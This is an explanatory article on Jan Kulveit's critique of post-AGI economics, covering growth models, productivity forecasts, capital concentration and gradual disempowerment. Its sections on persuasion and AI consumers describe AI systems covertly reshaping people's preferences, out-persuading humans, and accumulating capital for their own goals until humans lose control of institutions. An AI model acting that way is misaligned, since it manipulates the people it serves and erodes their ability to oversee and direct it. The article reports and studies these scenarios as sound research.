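# Jan Kulveit's critique of post-AGI economics

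## The post and the economic models it criticises

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) is an essay by AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit about how economists model a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. Kulveit published it on 4 February 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. The forum's moderators later curated the post, which recommends it to all readers. Kulveit has also co-written work on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover.

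Kulveit argues that most economic modelling of the post-AGI world is "irrelevant or actively misleading", and that people who rely on it end up more confused than people who admit that they don't know. He says economists vary the parameters of their models but keep the structure fixed. Growth may speed up and wages may fall, but humans remain the ones who consume, own and govern.

He grants that this habit worked for earlier technologies. Enthusiasts predicted that free access to most of humanity's knowledge, or instant communication with almost anyone, would change society beyond recognition. The economists who expected something more ordinary were mostly right. Kulveit thinks AGI is different because it may break assumptions so basic that economists rarely write them down.

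### What a standard growth model contains

The core of a textbook growth model is a production function:

Y = F(K, L)

Here Y is everything the economy produces in a year, K is capital (productive things that someone can own, such as machines, buildings, data centres and software), and L is labour. More of either input raises output, but if one stays fixed, each extra unit of the other adds less than the last. Firms rent capital and hire workers, and competition pushes the price of each towards what its last unit adds to output.

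The model then needs someone to receive the output. That is the household, which chooses how much to consume each year, c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, so as to maximise

u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

The function u gives the satisfaction from a year's consumption, and β, a number a little below 1, represents impatience. The household saves whatever it doesn't consume, and its savings become part of next year's K.

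Humans appear in every part of this model. L is human work, which nobody can own. The satisfaction in u is human, and u is exogenous, meaning that economists fix it outside the model and nothing that happens inside the model can change it. Firms maximise profit, but only on behalf of the households that own them. Saving makes sense only if a household that owns a machine this year still owns it next year, which requires property rights and a state willing and able to enforce them.

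A principal is a person or group for whose benefit and under whose authority others act. The standard model assumes that humans are the only principals. Even if an economist chooses a production function F in which machines do all the work, the output still goes to human households, because the model contains nobody else to receive it. Kulveit challenges these assumptions by arguing that AIs might own capital and spend it on their own goals, might change what people want, and might weaken the political arrangements on which property depends.

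### Economics as projection

Kulveit's particular objections reflect a general view of what economists do. He describes economic reasoning as projecting a very complicated reality onto something like ten numbers and a few differential equations. The hard part is choosing the projection, which means deciding what to keep and which concepts to use. Solving the equations is comparatively easy, and economists usually get it right. A reader who wants to know whether a paper is true of the world should therefore spend much more time on its assumptions than on its algebra.

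Kulveit thinks that in the best case the projection captures something important and the mathematics leads to a new insight, but that quite often an economist reaches an interesting conclusion by intuition and then picks a formal model that produces it. The conclusion may well be true, but the derivation supports it less than it seems to, because there are so many possible models that an economist with different intuitions could have found one that led to a different conclusion. A taste for surprising results, a fondness for some piece of mathematics or a half-conscious policy preference can also influence the choice of model.

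Kulveit notes that economists have made this criticism themselves. He cites Paul Romer's article "The Trouble with Macroeconomics" (2016) and Dani Rodrik's book *Economics Rules* (2015), in which Rodrik calls the role of mathematics in economic models purely instrumental.

The projection argument alone proves little about AGI, because every model leaves things out, including the ones that work. Kulveit must also argue, assumption by assumption, that the omissions matter here. The general argument does show where to look for errors, and it explains how a whole literature could be mathematically sound and still mistaken about the future.

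### Acemoglu's productivity estimate

In a footnote, Kulveit names two examples of what he is criticising. One is "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in economics that year. Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity (TFP), roughly the output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour.

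The method is to treat the economy as a collection of tasks. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is approximately the share of those tasks in GDP multiplied by the average saving on them. Acemoglu filled in the formula with other researchers' figures for which tasks AI could affect and how much it would save. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year with inputs of their own, and MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, sets the two side by side:

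| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share of value added, adjusted for AI exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years (the product) | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The results differ by a factor of ten, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three. Because the calculation only multiplies four numbers, it clearly illustrates Kulveit's point that the assumptions determine the results.

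*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a more recent working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, extends the range further. It models modest, substantial and extreme scenarios up to 2030, for which the MIT calculator lists TFP gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over six years. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year, the labour share (the fraction of national income paid as wages) falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

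These large disagreements are about parameters. No setting of the four inputs in the table produces an AI that owns or wants anything, so Kulveit's deeper complaint would stand even if economists agreed on the right numbers.

Acemoglu's estimates have changed only a little since 2024. In June 2026 he still gave a figure of roughly 0.55%, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated, in an interview by Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. A month later the economist Tyler Cowen pressed him on it in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Acemoglu answered, "If I were writing that today, I would revise my estimates," and said he would revise them upwards but not radically. He said the models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications businesses need to use them had developed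 slowly.

The aggregate data don't yet contradict him, though two years of data can't settle a forecast that runs to 2034. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate US productivity growth so far, and they attribute the recent pickup to factors that predate generative AI. They also think large and persistent productivity effects are likely to follow, and note that AI already seems to be speeding up research.

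Acemoglu may not be a fair target, because his paper doesn't model a post-AGI world. He told Lichtenberg that really huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and he doubts that AGI is close. So his estimate is best read as what AI would add by 2034 if nothing like AGI arrives first. Kulveit's objection still partly holds, because a reader who sees only the headline number can't tell that it depends largely on this condition.

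Other economists are more explicit about the limits of their forecasts. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they expect economic growth of perhaps 4–5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years because capabilities take time to turn into GDP. They decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.

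### Trammell and Patel on capital

Kulveit's other example does address the world after AGI. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

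Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past because capital and labour are complements. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As capital accumulates, each unit of it earns less, and workers, now the scarce input, earn more. This limits how much inequality grows when the rich accumulate capital. The evidence that capital and labour are complements is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, in which the finding that capital substitutes poorly for labour in the US economy held up well.

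The next step concerns the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. A common form of the production function, which isn't in their essay, makes the logic exact. Let

Y = [aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ]^(1/p)

where a lies between 0 and 1, and p measures how easily capital can stand in for labour. If capital earns what its last unit adds to output, the capital share works out as

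aKᵖ / [aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ]

As K grows without limit while L stays fixed, the capital share falls towards 0 if p is negative (complements), because Kᵖ shrinks towards zero, and rises towards 1 if p is positive (substitutes), because Kᵖ becomes far larger than the other term. In practice technology has grown alongside capital, and the capital share in rich countries has moved between about 20% and 40%.

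Trammell and Patel expect full automation to turn capital and labour from complements into substitutes. By full automation they mean that capital is abundant and that every good and service, or a close substitute for it, can technically be automated. People might still work, and might even earn high wages, but production would no longer require them. Robots would stay useful however many there were, and their owners' share of income would rise to 100%.

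From then on, the distribution of income is the distribution of capital income, and people hold capital far more unequally than they earn income today. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. It would probably go higher, because poorer households hold their wealth largely in their homes, which gain little from automation, while stock ownership is much more concentrated.

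If everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth after the transition, inequality would settle at a very high level. The essay uses a Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an illustration. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But the rich will probably keep saving more and earning higher returns, partly because the fastest-growing firms increasingly stay private, so small investors can't buy in. The gap would then keep widening, with no rise in wages to correct it. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment and put underused labour to work with it.

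Their remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries because investors can easily move capital. Full automation makes the coordination harder. An investor with equal holdings in two countries might respond to a tax rise in one by sending all new investment to the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade if the return were 5% a year, but by the end of the first year if it were 100%.

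Trammell and Patel are open about the limits of their essay. "We won't try to integrate these lessons with every thought one might have" about AGI, they write, and they make no claim about when AGI will arrive. They ask what follows if Piketty's picture of inequality comes true. Kulveit objects to narrow models that people read as forecasts, but not to deliberately narrow models whose authors mark where they apply. Trammell and Patel do invite some reading of their essay as a forecast. They advise readers on how to invest if they want their heirs to own a meaningful share of the future, and they suggest that devising a workable global capital tax may one day be the world's most pressing problem.

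Advice of that kind depends on who the owners are. Trammell and Patel foresee an economy in which even the entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down" by humans. The capital share can rise to 1 whether or not the owners are human, because the formula doesn't specify who holds K. The Gini figures are less meaningful without human ownership. If AIs came to hold most of the capital for themselves, a coefficient calculated across human households would describe how people divided a small remainder. The tax would also need a government able and willing to collect from the new owners on behalf of its citizens.

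### The questions Kulveit puts to modellers

Kulveit says that the most common approach is wrong, though he doesn't say that economists have ignored these problems. He would love to see more than five or ten economists working seriously on post-AGI questions. In the discussion under the post, he named Anton Korinek, lead author on the 2026 scenarios paper, as the central example of someone who avoids the mistakes. He concedes that economists have good reason to be weary of outsiders who worry about jobs without knowing the standard arguments, but tells them that his own complaint is different: "you're assuming answers to questions you haven't asked."

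He would like anyone who models the future with economic tools to answer four:

- Are AIs agents?
- How does the model treat AI consumption?
- Do AIs own capital in it?
- What system of government is compatible with the economy it describes?

Trammell and Patel come close to answering all four in a footnote about what would happen if the state owned all the capital. AI entrepreneurs would compete with one another and launch new products, so the AIs would be agents, at least in production, but they would own nothing and consume nothing for themselves. Private individuals would receive cash, decide what to consume and make the political decisions. Trammell and Patel put "hopefully" in brackets beside the cash payments, and they give no argument in the footnote that the arrangement would last.

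## Changeable human preferences and AI consumers

In the growth model above, the household's satisfaction function u never changes, which is a long-standing convention in economics. In 1932 Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of human behaviour "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". On this view, economists study how people pursue their ends and leave it to other disciplines to explain why people have those ends. George Stigler and Gary Becker went further in "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" ("there is no arguing about taste", 1977), proposing that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and what people have learned. They would say that someone who listens to more classical music every year has become better at enjoying it, not that her tastes have changed.

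Kulveit says economists usually assume that preferences are somewhat stable, somewhat self-interested and mostly outside the scope of economics. He accepts that this assumption has done little harm so far. Behavioural economists have found many ways in which people depart from it, but the broad predictions often stay much the same.

Some economists do model where preferences come from. Becker's *A Treatise on the Family* analyses how parents influence and invest in their children. Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier model how beliefs and tastes pass between generations. In a simple version of their model, a parent with some trait, such as a religion, passes it on directly with probability d. If that fails, the child copies a random member of society, and a fraction q of society has the trait. The chance that the child ends up with it is

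d + (1 − d)q

With d = 0.4 and q = 0.5, the chance is 70%. The formula also allows the child to copy an AI system. If half of the possible role models were AI systems without the trait, q would fall to 0.25 and the chance to 55%, even though no adult had changed their mind. Kulveit thinks this literature might be useful but says it rarely influences macroeconomic papers about AGI. He asks whether anyone is looking there.

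### The five-year-old and her parents

Kulveit expects AGI to break the assumption because, he suggests, adults dealing with AIs far more capable than themselves could be in a similar position to a five-year-old dealing with adults. A five-year-old has preferences, but her parents can usually change them. Sometimes they coerce or manipulate her, but often they just point out a consequence she hadn't thought of or show her something new. She also understands the world less well than adults do, so they could easily exploit her. And she absorbs beliefs without anyone arguing for them. If her parents are Christians, for example, she will probably believe in God.

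Much of this influence involves no lying, so a ban on deception wouldn't stop it. Societies instead protect children with a patchwork of laws, under which an adult may coax a child into liking spinach but may not groom her. A commenter under the post noted that such laws mostly prohibit conduct, because nobody has a good way to track how preferences change.

Kulveit thinks adults might need laws that protect their minds from some kinds of interference, though he isn't sure such laws would work. If a society adopted them, economists could no longer model it from classical liberal assumptions. Those assumptions treat adults as the best judges of their own interests, so a deal that both sides accept presumably benefits both. Nobody reasons that way about a deal between a company and a five-year-old, and Kulveit asks readers to imagine attempting the macroeconomics of people aged ten and under.

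Another commenter partly agreed. Modern societies already restrict addictive products and remain broadly liberal, so perhaps the law could protect a few areas of life and leave people free within those boundaries. That seems workable for slot machines or cigarettes, which each affect one kind of choice, but it would be harder for an AI that someone consults about work, money, health and politics.

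### Measuring welfare when tastes move

Economists usually judge how well off people are by how far their preferences are satisfied. That standard stops working if the seller can change those preferences.

Suppose Ana has $100 a month to spend on company. A dinner with friends costs $20 and gives her 10 points of satisfaction. An hour with an AI companion costs $2 and gives her half a point. Dinners give more satisfaction per dollar, so she buys five and gets 50 points.

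The AI company then gradually changes her tastes until a dinner gives her 4 points and an hour with the companion gives her 2. At the same prices, she spends everything on the companion and buys 50 hours, which give her 100 points and double her satisfaction. If an hour costs the company 20 cents to provide, it earns $90 a month from her.

| | Five dinners | 50 hours with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's old tastes | 50 points | 25 points |
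| Ana's new tastes | 20 points | 100 points |

Her satisfaction has halved when measured by her old tastes and risen fivefold when measured by her new ones. Her choices don't show whether she is better off either, because she could have bought the dinners or the companion's time at both points, and she chose the dinners before and the companion now. Prices and total spending haven't changed, so an economist looking only at those wouldn't notice that anything had happened.

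Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, treats this problem formally by restating the First Welfare Theorem, the standard result behind the claim that markets serve people well. According to the theorem, a competitive market under certain conditions reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Perrier adds a condition for economies with AGI: nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or how their preferences form unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it. Without that condition, manipulation resembles pollution, a harm that market prices leave out. In one of Perrier's examples, an AGI company sells a service and also shapes its customers' attention and tastes. The customers can end up worse off even if the service is cheap and supply equals demand.

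The remedy would also resemble a pollution tax, with a charge that matches the harm. But a regulator would first have to measure the harm, and for Ana that means choosing between the two rows of the table. Perrier thinks satisfying an induced preference is worth less than satisfying a self-formed one, which favours Ana's old tastes. The distinction is clear enough when a company has set out to change someone, but it is less clear in general because, as Kulveit says, cultural evolution selected much of what people want.

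### Evidence from persuasion experiments

Kulveit offers the analogy as an aid to intuition and cites no experiments. Several groups tested how persuasive AI is in 2026. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

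The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate. This fits the part of Kulveit's analogy about the child's weaker understanding of the world better than it fits a change in what people fundamentally want.

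In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. But most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

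A parent's influence is slower and less obvious than a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to that kind of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

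Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Evidence from the 2026 US midterm elections supports this. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli reports that when one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied, whereas a five-year-old can't ignore her parents so easily.

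These results are evidence against the idea that today's chatbots can fundamentally change people without their noticing. They are less relevant to Kulveit's argument, which concerns the influence of systems much more capable than humans, perhaps over a whole lifetime. They also don't measure preferences in the economist's sense. An opinion about a policy mixes values with beliefs about what the policy would do, and giving away 21 pence is one small choice, whereas a lasting preference would guide many choices for years.

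In an investment experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. Presumably the chatbot led participants to choose badly without changing what they wanted from an investment.

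Stigler and Becker could describe that result without any change in tastes, and one commenter defended the standard approach on similar grounds. The commenter argued that a superhumanly persuasive AI just changes the information and costs people face while they pursue the same ends. Even if this saves the assumption of fixed preferences, it doesn't save the link between choice and welfare, because the people who picked the worse fund did so freely and were still worse off.

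### The taste for human-made things

Some economists working on AGI share part of Kulveit's concern. In June 2026 Trammell appeared on Patel's podcast with Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Imas said that many models in the field "take demand as almost exogenous" and leave out the psychology of what people want.

Imas has studied a preference that could matter a great deal, the taste for things that people make or do. In one experiment, participants offered real money for an art print. Some learned that a person had made it and others that an AI had. When only one copy existed, participants valued the human print much more highly. When they heard that there would be 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, and the price of the AI print didn't change. Imas interprets this to mean that buyers of the single human print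 were paying for a connection with the artist, while participants saw the AI print as a commodity even when there was only one copy.

Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. This could include much more than the work of artists. For example, AI might do all of a doctor's paperwork and analysis, while patients paid extra for a human to deliver the diagnosis and support them. If people spent enough of their new wealth this way, wages could remain a large part of national income. Imas presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and says economists lack the data to know how much people would pay to keep a human involved.

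Trammell expects the relational share to stay small. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who hears that machines will one day make everything cheaper. The economist might predict that people would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new machine-made things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed negligible.

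In both scenarios, predictions about wages depend partly on assumptions about what people will want. Imas takes seriously the possibility that people will come to see an AI therapist as the better product. But he argues that natural selection should preserve or even strengthen the taste for human company, because someone who dislikes handing social life over to AI is more likely to find a partner and have children than someone who doesn't mind. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in future, and Imas accepted the point. Natural selection also takes many generations, while a company selling an AI companion could start trying to change people's tastes at once. The art-print experiment measured a taste that, as far as anyone knows, no advanced AI was trying to change.

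### When AIs are consumers

So far, humans have done all the spending. Kulveit thinks that if AIs owned capital and spent it on their own goals, that spending should probably count as consumption, which would make the AIs consumers.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people consume 80 and invest 20. Later it produces 1,000 units, of which 500 go to investment, 460 to AIs for their own purposes, and 40 to human consumption. GDP has grown tenfold and total consumption more than sixfold, but human consumption has halved. A model with a single household would not show this decline because it doesn't separate human consumption from AI consumption.

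GDP might not include the 460 units. National accounts treat the electricity that a company's AI uses to serve customers as a business cost, and a new data centre as investment. They have no household sector for AIs that buy electricity for their own projects.

On the podcast, Patel raised the extreme case of a von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that travels to another solar system and builds copies of itself there. Trammell pointed out that GDP includes only final consumption and investment goods, and wondered what would happen if the law recognised the probe as a person that owned itself. A copy might then resemble a child more than a machine, and national accounts don't record children as investment. Imas said the answer "completely depends on how we're doing the accounting". Trammell thought the labour share could even be high in such a world, "the way we usually count it".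 We could then infer little from a reassuringly high labour share about who was using most of the resources.

Economists could change the accounting rules, but they would still have to decide whose consumption matters. Perrier makes that decision an explicit part of the model. Before any trade takes place, the modeller assigns each AI to one of four categories:

- A *tool* has no welfare of its own.
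- A *delegate* chooses on behalf of a principal, and only the principal's welfare counts.
- An *agent* counts because it functions as a self-directed decision-maker.
- A *welfare subject* counts because of something like sentience or consciousness, whatever its role in the economy.

Humans always count, and everyone who counts has a welfare function W(x, r, s), where x is their consumption, r is their rights over their own choices, and s is the surrounding institutions, such as rules on delegation and manipulation.

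The categories change the verdict on the 460 units. If the AIs are delegates, the units belong in their human principals' budgets, and spending them on things the principals don't want is a failure. Perrier measures the gap as

D = U − W

where U is the delegate's objective and W the principal's welfare. In well-behaved cases, the principal loses at most twice the largest absolute value of D. A small misunderstanding of what someone wants therefore causes only a limited loss.

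If the AIs count as agents, the same 460 units are their consumption. The outcome may then be Pareto efficient even though people get only 40 units, because giving people more would leave the AIs with less. Pareto efficiency doesn't guarantee anyone a decent share, and people who own little would now be competing with AIs for theirs. Perrier doesn't claim that any current AI deserves to count as an agent, and the theorem holds however the modeller assigns that status.

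One commenter under Kulveit's post doubted that AI consumption would amount to much, arguing that AIs are cheap to employ because each one uses far less than a person. Even with a thousand AIs for every human, the commenter didn't expect them to consume more than humanity in total, and counted purchases that made them more productive as investment rather than consumption. If AIs started consuming on a vast scale, such as by collecting paperclips for the sake of it, the commenter would question whether anyone had solved alignment, the problem of getting AIs to pursue the goals people intend.

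This is a reasonable reply for AIs that work faithfully for people. But it means that modellers who leave out AI consumers are assuming that alignment has succeeded, and they should say so. Even an AI that consumed nothing could have a lot of influence, because by reinvesting everything it earned, it could end up deciding what most of the economy produced.

### Selection for accumulation

Trammell explained on the podcast how such an agent could come to dominate. He compared two people who start out equally rich. One eventually has enough of what capital can provide, while the other never does, perhaps because they want to explore the universe. The second person saves more and in the long run owns most of the wealth. The economy's spending then looks increasingly like theirs, and almost all of it goes to capital.

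To illustrate how fast this might happen, suppose both owners earn 5% a year. One reinvests all of it, and the other spends enough that their wealth grows by only 2% a year. If they start with equal wealth, the one who reinvests holds 95% of their combined wealth after a century. If that owner starts with just 1% of the total, they hold about 15% after one century and 77% after two.

Patel applied the argument to AIs. Evolution gave humans drives that helped their ancestors survive, and those drives now determine what the world economy produces. Competition among AIs, or among firms that contain them, would favour the ones that grow, and a preference for human baristas probably doesn't help a firm grow. Patel stressed that this could happen without AIs killing everybody. Imas agreed that he had no reason to expect a fully autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans.

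People who love accumulating wealth have always existed, but they haven't taken over the economy. Trammell attributes this to what economists call dissipation shocks, in which the rich die and their heirs squander the money or their foundations spend it. Patel adds that before index funds, even careful heirs found it hard to make a fortune grow as fast as the economy. An AI needn't die or have heirs, and a human who lived indefinitely wouldn't need to pass on their wealth either.

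Imas objected mainly that human preferences don't usually work this way. He argued that people tire of having more and often pursue wealth to be admired, which is why industrial magnates have built libraries. If people had enough of what capital provides, returns would also fall, and the rich would have less reason to keep investing. But he accepted that Patel's story is "totally right" for someone who wants accumulation for its own sake. When the others suggested that a few exceptions might be enough, he answered, "I have nothing to say about that."

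His objection is good evidence about most people but weak evidence about AIs, which needn't share human psychology. Accumulators also don't have to love wealth. Trammell mentioned people who want ever more resources to win political or religious influence, and utilitarians who would use them to create as many happy beings as possible. The argument is weaker where it assumes that accumulators can keep what they own for a century or more, without a government taxing it away or somebody stronger seizing it.

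## Human ownership, political control and gradual disempowerment

Reinvesting for a century works only if the owner's property rights last that long, and economists usually take those rights for granted. Kulveit points out that owning something often just means that a state or a company has a row for it in a database. The row is worth something only while a state can and will enforce it. The state must have more force than anyone who might violate the owner's rights, notice violations, and side with the owner even when the offender is powerful. Many owners under communist, colonial and other despotic governments found that the state would not protect their claims. Assuming stable property rights therefore also means assuming something about who governs.

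AI could give states more force and better monitoring, but their willingness to protect human ownership is harder to predict. A year before Kulveit's post, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argued that this willingness may not last.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" broadly, for how far any system, whether an AI or a government, gives people what they want. They think that economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned today. People keep them aligned deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and also as a side effect of doing the work and thinking these systems depend on. Kulveit and colleagues think the side effect matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't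 depend on human work and thought.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Most people who have money to spend have it because they can do useful work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Historically, the need for educated workers and motivated armies encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and those people can refuse orders. Culture depends on people too, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do.

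If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, the dependence goes away. No AI has to rebel for this to happen. Companies that insist on human managers lose business to those that don't, and governments that insist on human officers and analysts fall behind their rivals. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich but direct less and less of what happens. In the worse one, AI companies and AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks prosperous.

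Some critics think that Kulveit and colleagues overrate how well institutions serve people now. They don't claim that institutions satisfy people completely, and they cite failures such as the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence politicians and public attitudes. Still, if governments have often treated people badly while depending on them, then dependence protects people less than the paper suggests, and losing that protection would do less harm. However, even the worst governments in history needed people and collapsed when they couldn't support them, and a government that ran on AI might not have that limit.

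*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for some essential tasks, workers would keep much of their leverage.

### From lost wages to lost leverage

The paper's main concern is that if people lose influence in one area, they will find it harder to keep it in others. The clearest example is that a fall in wages would reduce the taxes people pay, which could weaken their political influence.

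Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits. The government taxes both at 30%, so it collects 18 units from wages and 12 from profits. Then AI replaces most workers. Output rises to 1,000 units, wages fall to 50, and profits rise to 950. At the same tax rate, the government now collects 15 units from wages and 285 from profits.

The government is ten times richer and could easily support everyone. But taxes on wages have fallen from 60% of its revenue to 5%. Schools and hospitals used to recover part of their cost because healthy, educated workers paid more tax, but now they are mostly an expense. A general strike, which would once have stopped the economy, would now barely affect the government. If AI also does the work of the police and the army, protesters can't hope that the people sent to stop them will change sides.

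The AI companies that provide most of the government's revenue have plenty of money and good reason to lobby for lower taxes. If they succeed and the government trims its support for people who have lost their jobs, those people will have less money to campaign, donate or sue, and so will be less able to resist the next cut.

Voters might not see this coming. Kulveit and colleagues plot a simplified path, based on earlier simulations by Korinek and a co-author, in which wages grow for a while as automation advances and then collapse before it is complete. People would have the most leverage while their wages were still rising, when they would have little reason to use it.

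The government could tax AI profits and share them out, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would make people rely on the state instead of the economy for support, at a time when the state no longer relies on them. The government would gain economic influence over citizens after they had lost their economic influence over it.

Their main real-world evidence is the rentier state, a country whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Such governments tend to be less answerable to the public and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, although it already was one, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. No established democracy has yet reached the point where hardly anyone's work matters.

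### The tax rate that nobody explains

The 2026 post brings this worry to economics. In a simple model of redistribution, people who own no capital receive

W + τR

where W is total wages, R is total capital income and τ is the share of capital income that the government gives them. With the figures above, wages are 50 and capital income is 950. Even if τ is only 5%, these people receive 97.5 units, nearly twice what they earn from work. As R grows, a smaller and smaller τ is enough, and the problem of lost wages looks easy to solve.

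The algebra is right, but the model doesn't explain what determines τ. An economist usually picks a value or asks which value would be best. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, τ depends on W, because people's ability to make the government pay them comes largely from their work. If wages vanish and τ also goes to zero, the size of R doesn't matter. A model that assumes human owners and voters stay in charge can't produce this outcome, whatever values the economist tries.

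Imas accepts the description, saying of his and Trammell's work on Patel's podcast, "We don't have any political economy in any of our models." He does think politics matters a great deal. He cited an argument that a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment can completely change the political climate, and he worried that if people moved gradually into worse-paid jobs, there might never be the sense of emergency that made governments act quickly during COVID.

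In "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches", a LessWrong post from February 2025, Kulveit compares what often happens when someone raises the problem to a shell game, because the hard part keeps moving into another domain. An economist who is asked how people will live without wages may answer that the state will redistribute, and that it will do so because voters will insist. What makes voters' wishes count, and who has been shaping those wishes, are then questions for political science or the study of culture. Each answer may be reasonable for a specialist who can assume that the other domains work normally, but those assumptions can't all hold if AI is changing every domain at once.

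### Staying invested in a changing economy

Kulveit had made a version of this case before the post, in a public reply to Trammell and Patel. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes part of the reply in *Dos Capital*, a commentary from the same week as their essay. Kulveit described two levels of "cope". At the first, people tell themselves that their labour will always be valuable. At the second, they consider that naive, but believe that their shares in AGI companies may be worth galaxies and that private property will always be "sacred and human".

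Kulveit relies on Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) to dispute that human ownership will last. Millidge starts with the landowning aristocracy at the beginning of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital, controlled the political system and were well placed to make the huge investments industry needed. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

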